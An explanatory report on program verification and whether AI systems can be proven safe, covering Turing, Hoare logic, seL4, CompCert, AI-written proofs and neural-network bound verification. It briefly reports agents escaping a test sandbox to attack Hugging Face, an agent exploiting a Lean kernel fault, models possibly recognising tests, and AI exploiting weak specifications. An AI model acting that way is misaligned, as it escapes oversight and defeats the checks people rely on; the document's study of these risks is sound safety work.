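# A theory of verifiable intelligence: what it would require and whether it is achievable

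## What a theory of verifiable intelligence would have to provide

A theory of verifiable intelligence would let people prove mathematically, before they rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system, what it will do and what it will never do. No complete theory exists. Several research programmes share this aim, which has no single founder or founding text.

The aim arises from how developers build AI today. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, until it performs well on a large body of data, and then they test it. Programmers of ordinary software, by contrast, write out its behaviour line by line. Testing a neural network shows how it behaved in the cases the testers tried, but a proof could also cover the cases nobody tried. The obvious precedent is the theory of computation, which gave ordinary computing a mathematical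 foundation.

### What the theory of computation supplied

Until the 1930s mathematicians had no exact definition of calculation by a fixed procedure. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by reducing what a person does when calculating on paper to simple operations. His imaginary machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. A number is computable if such a machine can write down its decimal expansion. Turing argued that these operations include all those that people use to compute a number.

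A finite table lists all of a machine's moves, so the table itself can be written on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing designed a universal machine that reads such a description and computes whatever the other machine would compute. A theorem about his machines therefore applies to every computer, whoever built it. He also showed that no general process can determine, from a machine's description, whether the machine will keep producing digits forever. Computer scientists now call this result the halting problem: no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Faster hardware does not help, since the limit holds for every machine that fits the definition.

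This definition separates what machines can compute from what they cannot, but it does not distinguish problems that take a second from problems that take a million years. Computational complexity theory does, by measuring how the steps and memory a problem requires increase as the problem grows. The investment firm Pebblebed notes in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that the results do not depend on the particular machine, and that they apply to every method anyone might invent because they concern the problem itself. For example, suppose a delivery driver must visit every address on a list and return home within a given distance. Anyone can quickly check a proposed route, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. Most specialists believe that none exists, although no one has proved it.

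John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted programmers to be able to prove that their programs work. McCarthy (1996), in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a reissue of an address from the early 1960s, took physics as his model. From Newton's laws one can deduce how the planets move, and from the basic assumptions of a science of computation one should be able to deduce the important properties of programs: that a procedure solves a given problem, that it finishes, that it needs fewer steps or less memory than another. He defined the meaning of a program as its effect on the current values of its variables. With that definition the question whether a compiler works becomes an equation. A compiler translates a program π, written in a language such as Algol, into machine code trans(π). Let ξ be the values of the variables at the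 start and rep(ξ) their representation in the computer's memory. The translation is correct if, for every π and every ξ,

rep(algol(π, ξ)) = machine(trans(π), rep(ξ)).

The left side runs the original program, then stores the result in memory. The right side stores the starting values in memory, then runs the translated program. If both sides always produce the same result, the translation has preserved what the program computes.

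McCarthy expected such proofs to make debugging almost unnecessary. A programmer would prove that a program meets its specification, a precise, formal statement of what a system must or must not do, and a computer would check the proof. *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (McCarthy, 1985) compares debugging to checking a theorem by substituting numbers. McCarthy did not expect the theory to be complete, because a result Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 implies that any mathematical theory of computation cannot prove some true statements. He thought that these would mostly be sweeping statements, such as the consistency of the theory itself, and that a theory could still be good enough for practical work.

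### The wish for an equivalent for AI

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) asked for "a general theory that links functional specification to physical states of affairs". They also explained why this is harder than verifying a compiler. Ordinary software is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed, known model of the machine that runs it, but an AI system, especially a robot, acts in surroundings that its designers only partly know. A statement like McCarthy's equation for a household robot would have to include the household as well as the program and the computer.

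A decade later the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, described how little of the wish had come true. He had spent several years on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and he judged that the field had progressed almost entirely by trying things and seeing what works. He worries that methods with only this support will fail when they matter most, against a system far more capable than its overseers. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, but that may be because it is safe or because it recognised the test and adapted its answers. Test results alone cannot distinguish these cases, and theorists have almost no theorems about what a model will do on prompts unlike those in its training. In reply, Aaronson offers a collection of separate problems on which theory might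 help, rather than a systematic programme.

Some researchers look for the missing theory in an explanation of why learning works. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare AI today to the study of electricity between Volta's battery in 1800 and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in 1864. They propose two principles. Sparse compositionality is the claim that the functions worth learning are built in layers from small parts that each take few inputs. They derive it from the requirement that a computer can evaluate the function efficiently. Genericity is the claim, which they acknowledge is partly conjecture, that such functions also give a simple learning algorithm usable signals about which way to improve. Even if both principles hold, they would explain why training tends to succeed, but would not be enough to prove that a particular trained system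 never takes a certain action.

In the 2026 essay *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains how the field came to do without a theory. Developers compare systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and then optimise for those scores, so systems improve whether or not anyone understands them. AI therefore relies on measured performance where aeronautics relies on known theory. Nguyen thinks this may be enough for building more capable systems but not for alignment, which also concerns what systems must not do. He notes that AI theorists have an advantage over physicists because code and numbers specify a neural network completely, so they can study the network itself rather than an approximation. However, people cannot make sense of this complete specification.

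Pebblebed argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to the "intelligence" in the project's name, so nobody can prove theorems about it, compute bounds on it or test for its presence. That goes slightly too far, because formal definitions of intelligence exist. But Nguyen regards them as idealisations for study, not as foundations, and observes that the word does not work like "mass" or "charge" in physics, because people keep revising its meaning as new systems appear. Pebblebed would rather build on computational hardness and confine AI systems behind problems that no machine can solve efficiently, as cryptographers do with attackers.

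The objection defeats a theory that has to measure intelligence, but it does not affect a proof that a certain system never sends a company's files outside the company's network. That proof is about a program and its outputs, and it holds whether or not the program is intelligent. Computational hardness obstructs verifiers as well as attackers. Aaronson points out that even deciding whether some input makes a given neural network output 1 is NP-hard, which means that in the worst case it is at least as hard as the delivery driver's problem.

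### Why testing cannot replace proof

The program in a cash machine reads the amount a customer requests, compares it with the balance and, if the balance is large enough, pays out the money and subtracts the amount. The bank's specification is that no balance ever falls below zero. If a programmer adds a fee of 2 euros, which the program subtracts after the comparison, a customer with 100 euros who withdraws 100 ends up at minus 2. A tester who always leaves a few euros in the account could make a million withdrawals without seeing this error.

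One bad withdrawal settles the claim that an overdraft can happen. The claim that no overdraft can happen concerns every possible sequence of requests, and no list of successful withdrawals settles it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, express the difference in the notation of logic. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, after running for s steps on input x, has violated the specification. For any given x and s one can check this by running the program. Then:

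- P is unsafe if ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s): for some input and some number of steps, a violation occurs.
- P is safe if ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s): for every input and every number of steps, no violation occurs.

An attacker needs only one exploit to show that some input makes the system do what it must never do, but a defender needs a proof that covers all cases to show that no input does. Logicians call the attacker's claim, which is existential, a Σ1 (Sigma-1) statement, and the defender's claim, which is universal, a Π1 (Pi-1) statement.

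In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities. The test results may all have been accurate, but they did not cover the path the agents took.

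A better search for exploits does not remove the difficulty. Kang and Kim show that the halting problem carries over to safety, so no procedure can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. They assume only that at least one program violates the specification and that putting a harmless computation in front of that program neither causes nor prevents the violation. They also consider a search in which an AI system trained on every exploit ever written proposes the attacks. If the search follows any computable rule for when to give up, it will still return "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. A better AI system finds more exploits within the same budget, but its failure to find one does not show that the program is safe.

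Real computers are finite, so in principle someone could prove what a machine will do by examining every state it can reach. But a computer with n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states, which is far too many to examine one by one. Just 300 bits give more states than the observable universe has atoms, and a real machine has billions of bits. McCarthy dismissed a similar appeal to finiteness by remarking that anyone who waits for an IBM 7090, a mainframe of the time, to repeat a state merely because it is finite will wait a very long time.

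Testing does support a weaker conclusion. If 10,000 withdrawals, drawn at random from those that customers make, all succeed, a statistician can infer with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such withdrawals fail. The inference holds only as long as future requests come from the same source. It breaks down under distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on. An attacker who searches for the one bad input causes such a shift deliberately. Kang and Kim recognise no degrees of assurance, so they treat any statement without a proof as unassured. That is stricter than most engineers need for ordinary faults, but much closer to the right standard when an adversary chooses the inputs.

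The halting problem does not rule out a proof about one particular program. Such a proof usually rests on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. For the original cash machine, the invariant is that the balance is zero or more. The bank opens every account with a balance of at least zero, and the program subtracts an amount only after checking that the balance covers it, so no step can break the invariant. By induction, it holds after any number of withdrawals. In the version with the late fee, the argument fails at the line that subtracts the fee, which is where the bug is. Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory, and for others nobody finds one. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system from the start so that a proof of its safety exists, rather than build it first and hope to prove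 it safe afterwards.

### Sound and complete verifiers, and two gaps

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A verifier is a program or procedure that examines a system and either approves it or does not. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every cash-machine program is sound and one that approves them all is complete. For programs in general, no verifier that always finishes can be both, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to nearly every question about what programs compute. Where safety is at stake, soundness matters more, even though it means rejecting some good programs. For example, a simple verifier for cash-machine programs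 might look for the comparison with the balance immediately before the subtraction and reject a safe program that makes the comparison somewhere else.

Soundness is a claim about software, and it can be false. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, people write proofs and a small trusted core of the program checks each step. Kang and Kim report that two releases of Lean in 2026 fixed faults in that core, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction. Even a faultless checker relies on its logical theory being consistent, and another theorem of Gödel's shows that the theory cannot prove its own consistency. But every proof in the theory shares this risk, and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

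Two larger risks remain even when the proof is correct. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The environment may not satisfy φ, or ψ may not be what people wanted.

The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people want from the system. A cash machine that never pays out meets the bank's specification, and so does one that pays a thief with a stolen card. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible, which can score well by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. People can repair each specification once they notice the fault, but nobody can prove that the repaired version is right, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to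 prove it against.

The modelling gap is the difference between the mathematical model used in a proof and the real system and its surroundings. The proof about the cash machine assumed that requests arrive one at a time. Suppose an account holds 100 euros, and two people with cards for it each request 80 at different machines. If both machines read the balance before either subtracts, both pay out, and the balance falls to minus 60. The proof is correct only for a bank with one cash machine. Kang and Kim find the same gap in the July breach, where the testers had treated a registry, the service through which the agents could download software packages, as if it could only fetch packages, when it could also send requests to other servers. A valid proof about the testers' model would not have prevented the agents' escape.

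### Five requirements

A theory that did for AI what the theory of computation did for computing would have to meet five requirements.

1. *A defined object.* The theory must state exactly what its proofs are about, as Turing did for computing. "Intelligence" will not serve, but a trained network will, since its code and numbers define it. An agent that uses tools and talks to people is a harder case, because someone has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and everything outside that line becomes an assumption.

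2. *A specification.* Someone must be able to write down the desired behaviour formally, and the formal version must lie close enough to what people want for its proof to be worth having. "No balance falls below zero" passes easily. Aaronson doubts that anyone can do the same for "this AI will be nice", and he suspects that most of the alignment problem lies there. Russell and colleagues thought even a literal formal rendering of a body of law far out of reach, and an unsatisfactory one if it came, because legislators rely on people to apply the law flexibly.

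3. *A proof method.* There must be a way to establish the specification for every case that it covers, together with a sound verifier that checks the result. A method may instead deliver a probability, as results in learning theory do, but then the theory must state which assumptions about future cases the probability depends on.

4. *An affordable cost.* The time, memory and human labour that a proof takes must not grow out of reach as systems grow. Checking 2ⁿ states is a proof method in principle and useless in practice. The price also includes any ability that designers give up to keep a system simple enough to prove things about, since a developer who can sell a more capable system without a proof has a reason to do so.

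5. *A justified link from the model to the world.* Users need grounds for believing that the assumptions φ hold where the system runs, and a way to notice when they cease to hold. Mathematics cannot supply these grounds. They come from measurement, inspection and experience, so a proof about an AI system in use is only as reliable as the empirical evidence that ties it to that system. For a program that sorts a list, the link is short and engineers have tested it for decades. For a system that advises patients or runs a laboratory, it has to include a description of how patients or chemicals respond to what the system does, and any error in that description passes straight through the proof.

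## Proofs about ordinary software, including proofs written by AI

Program proof works best for tasks like sorting a list of numbers, where everyone agrees what the result should be and a few lines of code produce it. Many such proofs use a notation based on one that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

{P} C {Q}

C is the program, P is the precondition, and Q is the postcondition. The whole line means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterward. P and Q together form the specification.

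### A proof about a sorting routine

For a sorting routine, the precondition is that the input a is a finite list of n numbers. The obvious postcondition is that the output b is in order, so that no item is larger than the next. But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets this postcondition, because an empty list contains no two items that could be in the wrong order. If the specification also requires b to be as long as a, a program that returns n zeros still passes. If it requires b to contain the same values as well, a program that turns 2, 2, 5 into 2, 5, 5 still passes. The postcondition therefore needs two parts:

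- b[i] ≤ b[i+1] for every i from 1 to n − 1;
- every number occurs in b exactly as many times as in a.

Insertion sort is a simple program that meets both. In each round it takes the next item, starting with the second, and swaps it leftwards until the item on its left is no larger. The list 5, 2, 4, 1 becomes 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 4, 5. The proof relies on a loop invariant, which is an invariant that every round of the loop preserves:

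*After k rounds, the first k + 1 items are in order, and the list contains every number as often as the input did.*

Before the first round k is 0, and a single item is always in order. Now suppose the invariant holds after k rounds. The next round only swaps items, so it neither adds nor removes any. The moving item stops where everything on its left is no larger and everything it has passed is larger, so the first k + 2 items are now in order. After n − 1 rounds the invariant covers the whole list and implies the postcondition. The routine also finishes, because the kth round makes at most k swaps. (An empty list needs no rounds at all.)

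Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues point out in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that such an invariant lets a verifier check one round of the loop without consulting the rest of the program. Finding the invariant is harder, and no algorithm can do it for every program.

The proof is about mathematical numbers, which have no size limit, but a computer usually stores each number in a fixed number of bits. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported an error caused by this difference that had gone unnoticed for years in Java's standard library. The library's binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list, located the middle of the list by adding two positions and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum can exceed the largest number that fits in 32 bits and turn negative. A well-known textbook had presented a correctness proof for a program with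 the same step.

### Two early objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proof would fail for real software. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, taught it, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere, which exposes mistakes. Proofs about programs don't get this scrutiny because they are long and dull, so nobody reads them. The three also thought that proofs could not keep up with changing software. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both program proof and testing, quotes their verdict that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification". A small change to a program may require a largely new proof, and programmers change real programs all the time.

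The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) objected on other grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can show what follows from the rules of an abstract machine, but no proof alone can establish what will happen when a physical computer runs the program, because whether the computer obeys those rules is an empirical question. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented their field. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) treated Fetzer's problem as one that arises wherever people apply mathematics to the world. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge, for example, also reason about a model of steel.

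Fetzer described what this report calls the modelling gap, and he was right that proof cannot close it. His argument refutes only the claim that a proof makes it certain how a running system will behave. A proof can still replace doubts about a large program with doubts about a description of the machine. Engineers can test that description, and many programs rely on the same one.

Proof assistants answer the worry about unread proofs, because their trusted core, or kernel, checks every step, even the tedious ones. People then have to check only the kernel, the specification and the model. The complaint about changing software concerns how much effort verification takes, and two projects begun in the 2000s tested it.

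### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and communicate. In 2009 its developers completed a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. This rules out, among other things, the memory errors through which attackers often take over a system. According to Donaldson, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the complete proof development has some 200,000 lines. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years. When the team later added one feature, redoing the affected proofs took about another person-year, much as the critics of 1979 had predicted.

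The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, that the processor behaved as described, and that the start-up code and several hundred lines of hand-written assembly had no errors. For some processors, the team later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled code matches the C, but the proof still relied on the assumption about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system. A proof that assumes the processor protects memory cannot rule out such an attack, and seL4's developers added a countermeasure for the affected processors.

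CompCert, a C compiler, has the kind of proof McCarthy had in mind, which shows that translation preserves meaning. Its theorem is slightly weaker than his equation, because C leaves some details open. If the source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program does only what the source program permits. Donaldson counts 42,000 lines in Coq, as Rocq was then called. About 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages involved, and the other 32,000 are proof. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, estimated that the work took about three person-years.

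In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and ten other C compilers on randomly generated programs. CompCert produced some wrong code, but the cause lay in the part that first reads the C source, which had no proof at the time. The tests also exposed a fault in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that must fit in 16 bits in the real instruction. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine instructions, caught the oversized numbers. The researchers found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's middle part, which the proof covered, but they found some in the middle part of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert was repaired, they tested it for six years of processor time and found no further wrong code.

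The proofs thus prevented the faults they covered, but they took more work than most projects could manage. Donaldson cites an empirical study suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a specification twice as long would need about four times as much proof. More automatic tools have trouble when code changes. Amazon uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier searches for much of the proof itself, and Amazon's engineers report that verified code sometimes fails verification after a small, seemingly unrelated edit.

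### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that although language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, this does little harm when they write proofs, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. In the theory's terms, the model is a prover, which supplies evidence, and the checker is a much simpler verifier. Kleppmann expects proofs to become so easy to produce that he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

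In "vericoding", a term used by the physicist Max Tegmark, a person writes a formal specification, and an AI system writes both the program and the proof that the program meets it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The figures come from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025), which tested language models on more than 12,000 specifications. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates do not rank the languages exactly, but Dafny's verifier fills in many steps that have to be written out in a Lean proof. On the easier task of proving an existing program correct, Tegmark reported a rise from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

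These scores understate what newer models can do. Donaldson thinks the leading models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement over earlier ones. They helped him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before, and he has since joined a project to build verified software for serving language models.

An AI author can exploit a weak specification more thoroughly than a careless programmer would. The postcondition for sorting restricts only the list that the program returns, so a routine that sorts correctly and also sends a copy of the list to a third party still satisfies it. Some programming languages rule out such side effects for certain kinds of function. In C, the specification has to forbid them, and the person writing it has to remember to include that requirement.

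### The proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the AI company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic collaborated on the work with Theorem, a firm that specialises in software verification.

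The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Each fuzz test passes a string of bytes to some part of a library and watches for a crash. The test thus already contains a specification, since the program should not crash whatever the bytes are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property that Claude proved for 239 of these tests:

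*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use, and an assertion is a check programmers build into the code. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below 64 MB, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

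Claude turned each test into a formal statement about the program compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. It then wrote a proof, which Rocq's kernel checked against the statement. If a bug made the statement false, Claude repaired the program and proved the repaired version. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, reports hundreds of hidden bugs. In one library, a counter that dropped below zero could make the program write outside its memory while decompressing a file. An image decoder failed only when it received about 64 MB of data and had more than 2 GB of memory available, a combination that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Other bugs included an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations, a vulnerability in the popular XML-reading library libexpat, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files.

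The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. The proofs are 180 million lines long according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but a billion according to the software engineer Alperen Keles. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 development. The computing bill depends on which figure is right, but the guarantee does not, because the kernel has to check every line in either case.

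The theorem covers only the parts of a library that a fuzz test reaches, so it is much narrower than a claim that the libraries are safe. It also doesn't require correct output, so a decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it. The model includes one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a description of how Linux behaves. It assumes a statically linked program, which contains all its library code. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, along with proofs for targets that needed no repair, and has invited others to check the work.

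A proof about compiled code does not require trusting the compiler, but it applies only to that compiled version. Compilers produce different instructions for x86 processors, which most laptops and servers use, than for other types of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what two security firms believe is the first published proof to cover a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish.

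### What people still have to check

When proofs take less work, it also becomes practical to prove stronger specifications. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published by a Google team in November, presents proofs about the library that implements the messaging app Signal's encryption, as it runs on ARM processors. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. This is much closer to what Signal's users want than the absence of crashes. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. People have to trust those 26,000 lines without a proof, and there are three times as many of them as there are lines of C code in seL4.

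*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) objects that this trusted part is hard to review. A person can confirm a bug report by running the program on the reported input. A proof itself needs no human review, but people do have to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover. Since a proof makes a claim about all cases, an error in any of these three can invalidate it. Keles therefore wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and to name the properties that someone has proved about a program.

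Keles's argument returns to the social process described in 1979. Researchers trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because colleagues had reviewed the specifications and built other systems on top, yet bugs still turned up. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. The number of people who can judge a specification has not grown nearly as fast, so some trivial or mistaken specifications will pass unnoticed.

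Recent cases support him. In 2026 a programmer fuzzed a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified software. Cryspen disputes Symbolic Software's good faith and has replied with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

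Errors can also enter when an AI system translates a program into the language of a proof assistant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had an AI model restate one of the company's software packages in Lean and obtained 16 sets of repairs from a few short prompts. The bugs were real, but a proof about the Lean version does not establish that the original code is correct, because nobody has proved that the two behave alike. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, suggest a partial remedy: if the formal version can run, engineers can feed it and the original program the same random inputs and look for differences. Testing cannot prove that the two agree, but it provides evidence for a step otherwise taken on trust, which is the kind of evidence Keles finds missing.

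An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much knowing the right rule matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, cases where a program breaks a rule it should follow. In one method, a Claude model attempted informal correctness proofs, which no proof assistant checks. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the supplied rule was the one the bug violated and so showed the model where to look. Some of the newer models had also memorized many of the older bugs in training, but that could help them with or without the rule.

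### Verified superintelligence

Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher who was chief scientist of the company Morph Labs in 2025, wants to extend independent checking far beyond software. He and Morph use "verified superintelligence" to mean an AI system that supplies evidence others can check with every output, so that nobody has to trust the system itself. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) summarises his reasons. Language models reason informally, which leaves room for error and manipulation, while a machine can check formal reasoning step by step. AI systems would therefore learn autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal logic. The results would also serve as reliable training data for systems that surpass human scientists in some fields.

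A major advantage of the proposal is that it requires no theorem about a neural network. The proof is about the output, so it does not matter whether a mathematician, a deceptive model or a random process produced that output.

This already works in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of AI agents had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. Lean checked the proof, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. In November an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines long, far more than anyone can read, and that the organisation behind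 Lean declared "full confidence" in it after running the checker. Mathematicians can accept such a proof because the statement is short and they had agreed on it long before any AI system tried to prove it.

Few requests come with a formal statement of what counts as a correct result. A checker can confirm that a sorting routine sorts, or that a timetable never puts two classes in the same room at the same time. It can confirm the arithmetic in a tax return and perhaps the application of some rules, but not whether the client has declared all her income. It can confirm that the trains in a holiday plan connect, but not that the family will like the hotel. Whether a treatment will help a patient depends on facts that only observation can supply, and nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a tactful letter. Keles compares software to a car, where engineers can specify the engine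 precisely but have no formula for a comfortable seat. In this comparison, the parts of software closer to the user are harder to specify, and much of what people ask of a chat assistant is hard to specify in the same way.

Even a perfect check of each output would not show whether the output is good to use. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers can come with a valid proof that it works. To rule out harm, the specification would have to cover the output's effects on the world, which the Guaranteed Safe AI research programme aims to do.

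Tegmark hopes to avoid relying on trained networks by using them only to discover knowledge, which they would then write out as ordinary programs with proofs. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the more of its knowledge it can write out this way. That may be true for sorting, encrypting or steering a rocket, where people can state what the program must achieve, but it is doubtful for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. A more capable network might produce a readable program for that task, but a proof would still need a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers train networks for such tasks because nobody can write that definition.

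## Proofs about the behaviour of trained neural networks

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but people can prove narrower statements about a network that recognises pedestrians. After training, such a network is a fixed function f. It takes a list of numbers, here the brightness of each pixel, and returns another list, here a score for each possible label. Most of the properties that researchers prove have the form

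*for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.*

X is the set of inputs the property covers and Y is the set of acceptable outputs, so they correspond to Hoare's precondition and postcondition. X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most one brightness step in each pixel, and Y every output in which "pedestrian" has the highest score. This property needs no definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled the photograph. The proof applies to one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so any further training requires a new proof.

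### How a verifier proves a bound

Most of these proofs concern networks built from ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and replaces a negative result with 0. In symbols, it returns ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0. Two units are enough to show the main methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1].

Suppose someone wants to prove that f(x) is never negative. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest value that each part can take. Since x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so does ReLU(x + 1), and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The difference is at least 0 − 1 and at most 2 − 0, so f(x) lies in [−1, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that f(x) is never negative, because the calculation ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. For f(x) to reach −1, the first unit would have to return 0,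 which happens only at x = −1, while the second returned 1, which happens only at x = 1.

Splitting the inputs into two cases tightens the bounds. For x in [−1, 0], the first unit returns a value in [0, 1] and the second returns 0, so f(x) lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the first unit returns a value in [1, 2] and the second a value in [0, 1], so f(x) lies in [0, 2]. The lower bound is 0 in both cases, which proves the property. The upper bound of 2 is still loose, because the true range of f is [0, 1].

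Another method, linear bound propagation, keeps x in the formulas instead of replacing it with numbers at every step. Because x + 1 is never negative here, the first unit simply returns x + 1. The second unit has a kink at 0, but its graph lies between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1.

Subtracting the upper line from x + 1 gives f(x) ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0. Subtracting the lower line with α = 1 gives f(x) ≤ 1. The method finds the true range without splitting. With α = 0, the upper bound would have been 2. Because the slope affects the bound, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines add up, so the verifier also has to split the problem into cases. It computes bounds for one case, drops the case if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it further.

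An exact solver instead searches for a counterexample, which for this network is an x in [−1, 1] at which ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is less than 0. Each unit is either off, with a negative input and an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its input. Fixing which units are on leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve efficiently. If the second unit is off, a counterexample requires x + 1 < 0, which is impossible for x in [−1, 1]. If it is on, a counterexample requires (x + 1) − x < 0, or 1 < 0. No counterexample exists, so the property holds. With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, such a solver is both sound and complete. Bounds without splitting are sound but can fail to prove a true property, as happened with the interval [−1, 2].

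The computation needed depends on how many units can be either on or off for inputs in X. With n such units there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million billion when n is 50. Verifiers rarely have to examine every case, because one good bound can eliminate many at once.

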